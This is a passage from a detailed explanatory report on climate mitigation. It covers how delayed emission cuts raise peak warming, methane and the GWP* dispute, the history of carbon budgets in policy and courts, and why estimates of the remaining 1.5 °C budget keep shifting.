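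In 2015, Stocker warned that the thermometer record understated the urgency, because delay was adding about 0.4 °C to peak warming per decade, two to six times the observed rate of warming. The two rates are now similar. Delay adds about 0.2 °C per decade, and *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C per decade. The rates don't measure quite the same thing, because Forster's also includes other gases and the loss of cooling from airborne particles. But when carbon dioxide emissions are flat, a year of delay adds only the warming from that year's emissions.

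### What the formula holds fixed

Allen and Stocker limited their result to what they called "pure procrastination", in which people do nothing useful while they wait. It doesn't cover a delay spent developing technology for faster cuts, because s would be higher when the cuts began. They also defended holding s fixed on grounds of fairness. A generation that puts off its cuts and assumes the next one will make steeper ones passes on a burden that grows without limit as the budget runs out.

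A late start with fast cuts can leave the planet cooler than an early start with slow ones. If emissions fell by 3% a year from today, people would emit a further 1,430 billion tonnes. If emissions instead stayed flat for ten years and then fell by 5% a year, the total would be 1,290 billion. The formula does not account for whether waiting makes fast cuts more likely.

Pfister and Stocker (2016), in *Earth system commitments due to delayed mitigation*, found the same thing in a climate model. Cutting emissions by 1% a year instead of 2% increased the warming caused by each decade of delay by 0.11 °C, and raised peak warming by 0.76 °C even if the cuts began immediately. They added that nobody can really choose the starting date and the pace independently, because technology may improve before the cuts begin, but countries may also build more fossil-fuel power stations and factories and then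 be stuck with them.

### Sea level and coral

Accumulated carbon dioxide affects more than temperature. Pfister and Stocker ran 1,170 emission scenarios, each at three levels of climate sensitivity, in a model that is simple enough to run thousands of times but has a three-dimensional ocean. They varied how fast emissions grew, when cuts began (between 2015 and 2045) and how fast emissions then fell.

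With emissions growing by 2% a year and the middle level of climate sensitivity, each decade of delay added 0.3 °C to peak warming if emissions were then cut by 5% a year, and 0.7 °C if they were cut by 0.5% a year. Each decade also added 8 to 21 centimetres to sea level in the year 3000, counting only the expansion of seawater as it warms. About 2 centimetres of that would appear by 2100, and the rest over the following centuries.

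Melting ice would add much more. Their model had no ice sheets, so they multiplied the expansion by a ratio taken from an IPCC report and got roughly 0.4 to 1.2 metres of total sea level rise for each decade of delay. They called this a rough estimate, and it assumes the ratio is the same in every scenario.

The estimates for coral are based on the chemistry of the surface ocean. Corals build their skeletons from aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate, and seawater holds less of what they need as it absorbs carbon dioxide. Reefs tend to grow where the water contains more than three times the saturation level of aragonite. With cuts starting in 2015, about 10–75% of the pre-industrial area of such water would remain in 2100, depending on how fast emissions fell. Each decade of delay would remove 25–80% of the area that people could still save. With cuts of 2.5% a year, starting in 2045 instead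 of 2015 would lose 96% of that area.

The highest percentages can be misleading because they come from the slowest cuts, which would save little of this water even if they started immediately. Each decade's loss is therefore a large share of a small area. Pfister and Stocker also thought their model might underestimate how much carbon land absorbs, which would exaggerate the change in the ocean. But they left out heat, which also harms coral.

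These results are for the world of 2015. Emissions have since grown by far less than 2% a year, and in the model each decade of delay does less harm when emissions grow more slowly, so the figures are too high for a decade of delay starting now. However, more than ten of the years that Pfister and Stocker treated as possible delay have now passed without sustained cuts.

### Methane

Methane stays in the air for only about 12 years on average. In the stock equation, that is a decay rate of about 8% a year, nearly the same as for the aldicarb in Long Island's groundwater. If a gas field leaks one tonne a year, the amount of its methane in the air levels off at about 12 tonnes. If engineers halve the leak, that amount falls towards six tonnes and some of the warming goes away.

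Steady carbon dioxide emissions keep raising the temperature, and halving them only halves the rate of warming, whereas steady methane emissions hold their warming roughly level and any substantial cut lowers it. Steady methane emissions still cause slight additional warming because the ocean is still responding to past increases. According to *What the ‘controversial’ GWP\*, methane metric means for farming emissions* (Dwyer, 2025), methane emissions have to fall by about 0.3% a year to stop causing new warming.

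So if the engineers fix the leak ten years late, less than a tenth of the extra methane remains thirty years after the repair. The temperature takes somewhat longer to recover because the ocean has stored some of the heat, but most of the extra warming fades.

Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, stays in the atmosphere for a century or more. Over the period that matters for a temperature limit this century, it behaves much more like carbon dioxide than methane.

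### How much delay can methane cuts offset?

In 2013, people also argued that governments could start with methane, soot and other short-lived pollutants, which seemed easier to cut, and deal with carbon dioxide later. Permanent cuts in these pollutants could lower temperatures by up to 0.5 °C, according to published estimates, and one suggestion was that this would give politicians two more decades to deal with carbon dioxide. Allen and Stocker calculated how much delay in cutting carbon dioxide would cancel the benefit.

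Peak warming from carbon dioxide was rising by about 1.8% for each year of delay. At that rate, a 2 °C peak becomes a 2.5 °C peak in about 12 years, so the 0.5 °C from the other pollutants would offset about 12 years of delay. It would offset 16 years if the peak were 1.5 °C, but only nine if it were 3 °C. The other pollutants would therefore make up for less of the delay if carbon dioxide proved hard to cut and its peak were higher.

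With today's slower growth, 0.5 °C divided by 0.021 °C a year gives about 24 years, so the suggestion of two decades now looks about right as arithmetic. It was always a weak reason for waiting, though, because countries can make the 0.5 °C of cuts only once and must keep them up permanently. After 24 years the benefit would be gone, and people would still be emitting some 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If countries made both sets of cuts now, they would keep the whole 0.5 °C benefit.

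The timing of methane cuts matters less than the timing of carbon dioxide cuts as long as peak warming is far off. Almost all methane emitted fifty years before the peak has left the atmosphere by then. Pidcock describes a companion paper by Allen and colleagues, which found that cutting short-lived pollutants would do very little to limit long-term warming unless carbon dioxide emissions also fell at the same time.

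That argument has weakened as the limits have come closer. At the current rate, human-caused warming would pass 2 °C in a little over twenty years, or about two methane lifetimes, so emissions over the next two decades will affect whether it does. Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) describes a study which found that keeping peak warming well below 2 °C requires strict methane cuts as well as net-zero carbon dioxide emissions.

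### The dispute over GWP*

Governments usually add up emissions of different gases by converting each into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The standard conversion, GWP100 (global warming potential over 100 years), compares the warming effect of a tonne of each gas over that period. A tonne of methane is equivalent to about 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and about 80 tonnes over 20 years.

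No single conversion to carbon dioxide works well for a gas that disappears in a decade or so. Dwyer quotes the IPCC's finding that GWP100 overstates the effect of a constant methane source on temperature by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five over the first 20 years. For example, a herd of cattle might emit 100 tonnes of methane a year, which is equivalent to 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide under GWP100. Those emissions add about as much warming as 750 to 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the herd has been the same size for decades, or 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes over the first 20 years if the herd is new.

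Allen and colleagues developed GWP* (pronounced "GWP star") to correct this. It treats a rise or fall in the rate of methane emissions as a one-off release or removal of carbon dioxide, so its result depends mainly on how emissions are changing. Methane from a herd that shrinks by 0.3% a year counts as close to zero, and if the herd shrinks faster, it counts as a removal. Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London told Dwyer that GWP* is a good way, at any level, to translate a path of methane emissions into carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The dispute is over how countries and industries might use it in their targets, which Rogelj criticises.

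The critics object first to the phrase "no additional warming", which some governments and farming groups use for a methane source, such as a cattle herd, that is slowly shrinking. Caspar Donnison of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls the phrase misleading because the herd still sustains the warming it has already caused. If the herd shrank quickly, some of that warming would disappear.

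They also object that GWP* measures change from a starting point, so a country with a large herd gets credit for a small reduction, while a poorer country that builds up a small herd gets a heavy penalty. Drew Shindell of Duke University says in Inside Climate News' *Top Climate Scientists Accuse the Livestock Industry of Pushing Fuzzy Math* that this rewards countries for being high emitters. Michelle Cain, who helped create GWP*, saw the problem too. In 2019 she wrote that a 24% cut in methane from New Zealand's livestock would offset the warming from the rest of its economy. The country could then have called itself climate-neutral almost at once, which she described as a free pass for every other sector.

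Allen replies that a metric doesn't determine what anyone should do. A country that burned coal for a century and then stops is usually called climate-neutral, although the warming from its past emissions remains. He says a methane source that declines by 3% a decade is in the same position in terms of temperature. He thinks governments with a temperature target need to know how much warming each activity causes, and that how much past damage a country should undo is a separate question. He also says that livestock farming is unsustainable globally and has to start shrinking. Frank Mitloehner of the University of California, Davis, who promotes GWP* to farmers, points out that the metric makes any increase in methane look much worse.

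Allen's comparison is right about temperature, but it leaves out what each country could still do to lower it. The coal-burning country can lower the temperature further only by removing carbon dioxide from the air, which is slow and expensive, while the livestock country can do so by keeping fewer animals. If the livestock country settles for "no additional warming", it gives up cooling that is still available, and it gives up more the longer it waits.

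The choice of method has already affected policy. New Zealand had planned to cut methane from livestock and waste by 24–47% between 2017 and 2050, and its Climate Change Commission had recommended raising the lower end of that range to 35%. Twenty-six climate scientists warned in an open letter in June 2025 that the government's plans could set a dangerous precedent (*Scientists accuse Ireland and New Zealand of using accounting trick*, The Irish Times, 2025). That October, the government lowered the target to 14–24%, in line with a "no additional warming" approach.

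Ireland has considered a similar approach for its 2031 to 2035 carbon budget. In May 2026, 42 scientists urged it not to adopt one, and Inside Climate News reports their estimate that it would let the country emit the equivalent of 9 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide. The scientists acknowledged that the approaches have their roots in "legitimate scientific methodologies", in a statement quoted in Agriland's *Scientists express ‘concern’ about ‘misuse of new approaches to methane’*. Dwyer also reports Rogelj's suggestion for using GWP* in a way that might avoid the unfairness. It would be applied to the world as a whole, and each country would then get a methane budget per person, so a country with a large existing herd would get no extra allowance.

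## How did carbon budgets change the argument about when to act?

Until about 2009, governments mostly aimed for a stable concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, or for a percentage cut in emissions by a given year. Many emission paths seemed to lead to either goal, so the timing of the cuts looked largely like a question of cost. Under a carbon budget, each tonne emitted now reduces what can be emitted later, and emissions must fall to net zero whatever the limit is. Campaigners, investors and judges have since used that argument. But global emissions have kept rising, and some experts think budgets can make delay easier to defend.

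### Stabilisation and percentage cuts

In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They did not say what that level was. In *Changing climate change* (2020), Bård Lahn of the CICERO climate research centre in Oslo describes how scientists and governments tried to work it out. Climate scientists estimated how much warming each concentration would eventually cause, and economists looked for the cheapest emission path to that concentration. The IPCC's 2007 report still compared policies in this way.

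The method had a scientific weakness. According to the University of Oxford, researchers could build plausible climate models in which the same concentration produced two or three times as much warming as the best estimate, and observations could not easily rule those models out. The method also never required emissions to end, because holding a concentration steady takes continued emissions. Within this framing, it was sensible for economists in the 1990s to argue over how much of the emissions cuts to leave for later.

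Percentage targets left timing open in a different way, because they set emissions for one year but not for the years before or after. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and sets a target of halving that within 30 years. Each path in the table meets that target. The last column uses the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne.

| Path to a 50% cut in year 30 | Total emitted by then (billion tonnes) | Warming added (°C) |
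|---|---|---|
| All cuts in the first five years, then flat | 650 | 0.29 |
| Straight line | 900 | 0.41 |
| Flat for 25 years, all cuts in the last five | 1,150 | 0.52 |

The slowest path adds almost 0.23 °C more than the fastest. On all three, people are still emitting 20 billion tonnes a year at the end, which would add another 0.9 °C over the following century.

In *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, McLaren (2020) questions the view that climate targets changed because policy caught up with better science, and Lahn's interviews with the scientists involved also suggest that the move to budgets was more complicated.

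### From planning tool to physical limit

In *A history of the global carbon budget*, Lahn (2020) identifies three main shifts since the 1980s in how scientists thought budgets could help policymakers. He relates them partly to developments in climate science and partly to changes in international policy.

The carbon budget began as a planning tool. In 1989, Florentin Krause, Wilfrid Bach and Jonathan Koomey proposed that governments choose a limit on warming, calculate the total emissions that would fit within it, and then set milestones for cutting emissions. Lahn (2018) points out in *The history and politics of the carbon budget* that the European Union in effect adopted the warming limit and the milestones but skipped the budget. It therefore had no total to check the milestones against.

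Lahn's likely explanation is that stabilisation already dominated the debate, and a concentration target required a yearly emission path rather than a single total. Scientists also believed that the timing of emissions affected how much warming they caused. Krause and his colleagues warned that a budget could only be approximate.

The physics that removed this objection emerged gradually. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting published an early version of the result in 1993. In 2008, Caldeira and Damon Matthews showed that stabilising the temperature at any level requires emissions close to zero. The papers of 2009 then quantified the totals. Some of the scientists told Lahn that the models behind the IPCC's earlier reports had already shown the proportionality. One recalled that the point had seemed so obvious that they were unsure it deserved a paper.

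The new budgets carried more authority because they came from physical science, while earlier ones had depended on an economist's choice of emission path. One scientist told Lahn that the new kind needed no scenarios, economics or optimisation, a claim that later critics disputed.

Several of the researchers also wanted to change policy. Myles Allen and his colleagues argued that a target for total emissions would be less sensitive to scientific uncertainty than a target for concentrations. Malte Meinshausen's team wrote with the December 2009 Copenhagen climate summit in mind. Some of the scientists worried about the timing, because a fixed total raises the question of who gets how much of it.

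Carbon budgets immediately raised the question of how countries should share them. A German government advisory council used Meinshausen's figures to propose dividing a global budget among all countries. Chinese experts developed a version that counted past emissions as well as future ones, and other groups used the idea to argue that rich countries had already exceeded their share and owed compensation.

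### The IPCC report and the Paris Agreement

When the scientists presented their 2009 results to UN negotiators, they learned that policymakers could not really consider the findings until the IPCC had assessed them. Governments had not asked the IPCC for carbon budgets. The idea came from the researchers writing its chapter on long-term climate change, some of whom had worked on the budget studies. They needed something new to say because the modelling had changed little since the previous report.

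Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. At the meeting in September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage on cumulative emissions. One complaint was that its main chart focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other gases. Scientists elsewhere compiled new figures whenever delegates asked, and the argument ran into the early hours of the last day. With a press conference approaching, the objectors gave in.

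The IPCC's overall summary, published in 2014, went further by including a table of budgets for 1.5, 2 and 3 °C alongside the much larger amount of carbon in the world's fossil fuels. Some developing countries had asked for the 1.5 °C figures. Little research had been published on that limit, so scientists calculated the figures for the summary from model runs designed for higher temperatures. Delegates did not dispute the comparison with fossil fuels, and some of the scientists wondered whether the Saudi government had noticed it.

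In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. They also agreed to balance greenhouse gas emissions with removals in the second half of the century. The Kleinman Center's *Targeting net zero emissions* calls this wording ambiguous, but people generally read it as a net zero target. In a review before the conference, experts had told governments that halting warming at any level would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions.

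The University of Oxford says Allen's group inspired that clause, net zero laws in the UK and the European Union, and China's pledge to be carbon neutral by 2060. The university has an incentive to overstate its own influence. Lahn also traces the clause to the budget research, but credits several teams and the IPCC's procedures.

The agreement sets a temperature limit and an end point, but no budget for the years between, much as in Europe in the 1990s. Each country decides how much to cut and when.

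### Unburnable fossil fuels

A carbon dioxide budget can be compared directly with the carbon in known reserves of coal, oil and gas. Bill Hare made this comparison for Greenpeace in 1997, and again as a co-author of Meinshausen's 2009 paper. Burning all the known reserves would release far more carbon dioxide than the budget for 2 °C allows.

Carbon Tracker, a British think tank, took the comparison to investors in its 2011 report *Unburnable Carbon*. If governments kept warming to 2 °C, energy companies could never burn or sell much of the fuel they owned, so anyone investing in more of it risked losing money. Jeremy Leggett, one of Carbon Tracker's founders, had worked on the Greenpeace report with Hare.

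The American writer Bill McKibben brought the same arithmetic to a wider audience in a 2012 essay for *Rolling Stone*. He had named his campaign group, 350.org, after a carbon dioxide concentration of 350 parts per million. After the essay, he campaigned mainly on the budget.

Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins worked out which fuels would have to stay in the ground. In *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming to 2 °C* (McGlade and Ekins, 2015), they estimated that the following shares of reserves should remain unused between 2010 and 2050:

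| Fuel | Share of reserves left unused |
|---|---|
| Oil | a third |
| Gas | half |
| Coal | over 80% |

Developing the Arctic's oil and gas did not fit within the limit, and neither did any increase in unconventional oil, such as oil from tar sands. Capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and storing it underground made only a modest difference. Carbon Brief's *Meeting two degree climate target means 80 per cent of world's coal is "unburnable"* explains that the technology is expensive, would not be available until 2025 and could spread only so fast.

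The split between fuels is less certain than the overall conclusion. A budget fixes only the total carbon, so the shares of oil, gas and coal depend on what modellers assume about costs and demand. But if existing reserves exceed the budget, the world can burn fuel from a new mine or oil field and stay within the budget only if someone else leaves more in the ground.

Carbon budgets also widened the meaning of delay, because in the years before cuts begin, companies spend money finding and developing fuel that they will later want to sell. McGlade and Ekins found that governments would exceed the temperature limit they had agreed to if each followed its instinct to extract all of its own fuel.

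### The UK's five-year budgets

Under the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, each legal "carbon budget" limits the country's emissions over five years. Legislators choose these national limits, which are not shares of the global carbon budget despite the shared name. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set similar limits, capping each industrial country's average emissions from 2008 to 2012.

Even so, they have some of the effect of a fixed total, because high emissions in one year require lower emissions in another year of the same period. Successive budgets also limit what the country can emit before 2050, the deadline a 2019 law sets for reaching net zero.

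A country's total emissions depend on when it makes its cuts, as well as on the date it reaches zero. If it emits 100 units a year and cuts them in a straight line to zero over 25 years, it emits 1,250 units in all. If it waits 15 years and then cuts in a straight line to zero over the last ten, it meets the same deadline but emits 2,000 units.

*Zero Carbon Sooner*, a working paper that calculates a fair remaining budget for the UK, likewise concludes that policy has to specify a date and a path. Whether the UK stays within that budget also depends on whether it counts the emissions produced inside its borders or those from everything its residents consume, including imported goods.

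In 2008, the year of the Act, Kevin Anderson and Alice Bows were already criticising climate policy for concentrating on long-term reduction targets with little regard for the emissions along the way. They calculated a global budget for 2 °C as a contribution to the British debate. The Act's five-year budgets partly address their criticism, but they don't ensure that the UK stays within any particular share of the global total. If legislators set the budgets too high, the country could meet every one and still emit too much.

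### The German ruling

Germany's climate law of 2019 required emissions in 2030 to be at least 55% lower than in 1990, and set yearly emissions limits for each part of the economy until then. For later years, it only required the government to set further limits in 2025. Several groups of people, including children and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged the law in court, arguing that it would force an "emergency stop" after 2030.

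The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* compared the emissions allowed by German law with a national carbon budget. Germany's environmental advisory council had calculated that the country could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, its share by population of a global budget with a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75 °C. The law allowed roughly 7 billion tonnes of all greenhouse gases by 2030, of which a little over 6 billion would be carbon dioxide. That would leave less than 1 billion tonnes of the budget, barely enough for another year.

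The court treated this as a threat to freedom. Almost everything people do, including work, travel and heating, still causes some emissions. Once the budget is nearly gone, the state would have to restrict those activities severely to meet its constitutional duty to protect the climate. Each tonne the law allows today brings that point closer and leaves less time to develop alternatives. The judges held that one generation may not use up much of the budget while making little effort to cut emissions and leave the next with a drastic burden.

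This argument is about the burden of emissions cuts, which have to be steeper the later they begin. It does not depend on how much damage a hotter climate would do to the people who brought the case.

The judges rejected the claim that the state had failed to protect people from climate change, and they left the 2030 target in force. They did not find that Germany was emitting too much. The budget was too uncertain to use as an exact legal limit. The IPCC had put the uncertainty in the climate's response alone at 400 billion tonnes in either direction. Germany's share of that, based on its 1.1% of the world's population, is 4.4 billion tonnes, or about two-thirds of its national budget.

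But the true budget could as easily be smaller than the estimate as larger, and emissions are practically irreversible. The judges therefore required legislators to take the estimate into account. They found the law unconstitutional because it lacked an adequate plan for the years after 2030, and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to provide one. The court also doubted that a plan first drawn up in 2025 would leave people enough time to prepare (*Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021).

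The ruling gives less guidance on how countries should share the budget. Two of the complaints put Germany's share at 3.465 billion tonnes, about half of the advisory council's figure. The judges said the constitution prescribes no method of division but also bars the state from choosing its share arbitrarily. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, a legal analysis of the decision, concludes that the court's reasoning cannot settle how to divide the remaining budget among countries.

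### Talk, law and emissions

Oliver Geden, a German climate policy researcher, argued in 2018 that budgets had changed how governments talked about the climate internationally, but not what they decided or did. The German ruling is evidence against his claim about decisions, at least within one country. The judges used a budget to show why a plan that stopped at 2030 was not enough. The net zero clause in the Paris Agreement is weaker evidence, because it does not commit any particular country to a total.

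Geden's criticism is harder to answer on emissions, which are higher than when the budget papers appeared in 2009. Their growth has slowed, partly because of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles. Budgets may have strengthened political support for these technologies, but cheaper equipment and worries about air pollution and imported fuel would have helped them anyway. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the budget idea, so its effect on them is unknown.

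Some critics think carbon budgets can encourage delay. Caldeira, who helped discover the physics behind them, objected to calling any emissions "allowable". He expected politicians to use up the allowance and "let the guys down the road deal with it". Scientific American's *To Get to a Zero-Carbon World, a Firm Time Line Is Needed* reports that Geden and other experts thought budgets might give leaders a false sense of security about how much time they had left.

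The way people count the budget can add to the problem. In Energi og Klima's *Beyond carbon budgets*, Glen Peters, a climate researcher at CICERO, compares 13 scenarios that modellers call "below 1.5 °C". The median total emitted before net zero is 720 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and warming peaks at 1.6–1.8 °C. Removing carbon dioxide from the air then lowers the median total to 310 billion tonnes by 2100.

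Both numbers can be called the budget for 1.5 °C. So a government could plan for the world to emit more than twice the final total by mid-century and still call its plan compatible with the limit, provided that someone removes the excess later. Most of the people promising that removal would leave office before anyone could check whether it had happened.

Peters also argues that the budget is not a purely physical number, because its size depends on what people assume about methane and other gases and on which definition they choose. He concludes that a budget is too coarse a measure to guide policy, and that governments need to look at the whole emission path.

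Some experts would replace the budget with a firm date for net zero. A date is easier to understand and does not change whenever scientists revise an estimate. But it allows long delays if nothing limits emissions in the meantime, as the example of the country that waits 15 years shows. The UK's five-year budgets and the German court's demand for targets after 2030 both address that weakness. They require decisions about the intervening years, so voters and judges can check progress before the deadline.

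## Why do estimates of the remaining budget move, and what happens when it runs out?

The remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C is now about three years of emissions, and a single revision can change it by a year's worth or more. Scientists calculate the budget from the gap between the warming so far and the limit. That gap is small, so a small change in the estimate of past warming has a large effect on the budget. These revisions change how soon the world is likely to pass the limit, but most don't change how much warming each tonne adds. When the budget runs out, warming continues past the limit, and coming back below it would probably require removing hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

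### From degrees to tonnes

Scientists start with the chosen temperature limit. They subtract the warming people have already caused, the further warming they expect from methane and other pollutants, and any warming that would follow net zero. The remainder is the warming that future carbon dioxide can still cause, and the TCRE converts it into tonnes:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − expected non-CO₂ warming − warming after net zero) ÷ TCRE

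Forster's team updates the IPCC's main climate indicators every year. For past warming it uses an average over the latest ten years, so the division gives a budget counted from the middle of that decade. The team then subtracts everything people have emitted since, along with a small allowance for thawing permafrost and similar effects. This is the 2026 calculation for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C:

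| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Limit | 1.50 °C |
| Human-caused warming, 2016–2025 average | −1.24 °C |
| Expected warming from other pollutants | −0.10 °C |
| Warming after net zero (best estimate) | 0 °C |
| Left for carbon dioxide | 0.16 °C |
| Divided by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes | 356 billion tonnes |
| Emitted from the middle of the decade to the end of 2025 | −213 billion tonnes |
| Permafrost and similar effects | −7 billion tonnes |
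| Left at the start of 2026 | 136 billion tonnes |

The team's published figure is 130 billion tonnes, presumably because it works with unrounded inputs.

The 0.10 °C for other pollutants depends on choices people have yet to make. Forster's team assumes that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. Cutting sulphur dioxide adds warming because the gas forms particles that reflect sunlight. Depending on how far these emissions fall, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the entire remaining budget. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, reports in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that methane emissions rose by 3.5% between 2020 and 2023 rather than falling.

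### Why hundredths of a degree matter

Raising the estimate of past warming by 0.01 °C takes 22 billion tonnes off the budget, about half a year of emissions. That is a sixth of the budget for 1.5 °C but only 2% of the budget for 2 °C. An upward revision of 0.06 °C would reduce the 1.5 °C budget to zero.

Scientists don't know past warming nearly that precisely. Forster's team gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C for the 2016–2025 average. With everything else in the table unchanged, the low end would leave about 670 billion tonnes, and the high end would mean that people had already emitted about 440 billion tonnes too much. The "even odds" attached to the 130 billion tonnes cover only the uncertainty in the TCRE, not the uncertainty in past warming.

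Errors in the emissions record affect the budget much less. Concrete slowly absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, and new research suggests that it absorbs less than scientists had thought. Carbon Brief explains that this is largely why the latest estimates of past fossil emissions are about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than the previous ones. The budget calculation subtracts five years of emissions, so the revision changes the budget by 1.5 billion tonnes. Changing the estimate of past warming by less than 0.001 °C would have the same effect.

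### The record for 1.5 °C

In its 2021 report, the IPCC put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (Lamboll et al., 2023) put it at about 250 billion tonnes from the start of 2023. Emissions over those three years explain only about half of the difference.

Forster's team explains the full drop of about 370 billion tonnes between the IPCC's estimate of the remaining budget and the team's own 2026 figure. Emissions used up about 250 billion tonnes, or two-thirds of the drop. The rest came from revisions. The largest, about 100 billion, was made because updated models gave sulphur and other particles a larger cooling effect, which means that more warming will appear as the air gets cleaner. A newer set of emission scenarios lowered the budget by about 10 billion,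 and higher estimates of recent warming lowered it by a few tens of billions more.

Then the estimate stopped falling. Cosmos' *Three years until we reach 1.5 °C global warming, scientists warn* reported the team's figure of 130 billion tonnes from the beginning of 2025. A year later IGCC, the project under which the team publishes its indicators, again gave 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, even though people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that estimated human-caused warming had risen by less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. Emissions of 42 billion tonnes correspond to only 0.019 °C of warming, so a small change in the warming estimate can offset them.

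The Global Carbon Project publishes higher figures:

| Estimate | Counted from | Budget for 1.5 °C at even odds (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | January 2020 | 500 |
| Lamboll and colleagues | January 2023 | 250 |
| Forster, 2025 edition | January 2025 | 130 |
| Forster, 2026 edition | January 2026 | 130 |
| Global Carbon Project, 2025 edition | January 2026 | 170 |
| Global Carbon Project, 2026 edition | probably January 2027 | 150 |

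### Why the two groups differ

The Global Carbon Project's estimate of the budget remaining from January 2026 was 40 billion tonnes higher than that of Forster's team. Its next estimate, published in November 2026, was 150 billion tonnes, but neither its announcement nor CSIRO's summary gives the date from which that budget is counted.

The gap and the missing date most likely come from averaging two estimates, the IPCC's 500 billion tonnes and the most recent figure from Forster's team, after subtracting from each what people have emitted since its start date.

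| Billion tonnes | 2025 edition, from January 2026 | 2026 edition, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC figure less later emissions | 250 | 207 |
| Latest Forster figure less later emissions | 88 | 87 |
| Average | 169 | 147 |
| Published by the Global Carbon Project | 170 | 150 |

The average matches both published figures to within rounding. If the 150 billion tonnes were counted from January 2026, the same method would give 190, so the start date is much more likely to be January 2027. That would also match the 2025 edition, which came out in November and counted from the following January.

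The Global Carbon Project appears to give half the weight to the IPCC's older estimate, which came before the revision for sulphur and other particles, while Forster's team uses only the updated inputs. If so, the two groups don't disagree much about the climate.

### How fast people are using it up

The Global Carbon Project projects that people will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, compared with 42.8 billion in 2025. Fossil fuels and cement account for 38.2 billion tonnes of the 2026 total. The project expects emissions from oil to fall by 1.9% and from gas by 0.3%, and those from coal to rise by 0.6%. It expects fossil emissions to fall in China, the United States and the European Union but grow by 4.4% in India.

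The projected 0.4% fall in fossil emissions has a range of −1.5% to +0.6%, so these emissions may turn out to have risen. Land use accounts for the other 5.1 billion tonnes and is harder to measure. Carbon Brief calculates that if land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen slightly, to 42.6 billion tonnes. The total is uncertain even for a year that is over. *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the paper behind the projections, gives a margin of 3.2 billion tonnes either way for 2025.

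At the 2026 emissions rate, the budget from Forster's team runs out around the beginning of 2029. The Global Carbon Project's budget lasts until the middle of 2030 if it counts from January 2027. So the two estimates look very different in tonnes but run out less than a year and a half apart.

Warming may reach 1.5 °C before or after the budget runs out, because other pollutants also affect the temperature and past carbon dioxide emissions may still cause slight warming or cooling. Based on the current level and rate of human-caused warming, Forster's team estimates that it will reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

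### Does a moving estimate weaken the case against delay?

Emissions in 2025 reduced the remaining budget, even though the estimates before and after that year are both 130 billion tonnes. The revision that offset those emissions would have happened whatever people emitted. If they had emitted nothing in 2025, the budget at the start of 2026 would have been about 172 billion tonnes, and the planet would have been heading for about 0.02 °C less warming.

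Most revisions change the remaining budget without changing the harm from each tonne. If scientists lower their estimate of past warming, the limit is further away, but they still expect the next billion tonnes to cause the same amount of warming. The TCRE is the exception, because if it were lower, each tonne would cause less warming. Its likely range is wide, but all of it is well above zero. Allen and Stocker's formula for the warming added by each year of delay doesn't include the remaining budget.

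How much a change in the budget affects the required cuts depends on the temperature limit. For 2 °C, taking 40 billion tonnes off the budget raises the required yearly cut from 4.1% to 4.2%. For 1.5 °C, the difference between the two groups' estimates raises it from 25% to 33%. Neither of those rates is plausible, so a more precise budget for 1.5 °C would not change what governments should do next year.

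Changing budget estimates make exact deadlines unreliable. The *Cosmos* headline gave the world three years until 1.5 °C, and a year later the remaining budget was again about three years of emissions. Readers who remember both could reasonably doubt that the deadline meant anything. The headline also equated using up the budget with reaching 1.5 °C, which is only roughly right. "Another year at this rate adds about 0.02 °C" is a less dramatic warning, but it would have been correct in both years.

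### What happens when it runs out

The carbon budget for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C has probably run out already. Climate Change Tracker puts it at 30 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, and at this year's rate people had emitted that much by about September. The chance of staying below 1.5 °C then fell below 83%, with no sudden change in the weather, and each further tonne has lowered it more. When the budget for a 50% chance runs out in a few years, the chance will fall below 50% just as gradually.

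The true budget may be negative, in which case the world would pass the limit even if emissions stopped today. When Forster's team includes uncertainty about warming after net zero, along with other effects that the main estimate leaves out, the budgets for a high chance of staying below low temperature limits fall below zero.

Few experts still expect warming to stay below 1.5 °C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach "inevitable" after decades of insufficient action, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Discussion has therefore moved to overshoot, which means exceeding the limit with the aim of returning below it later.

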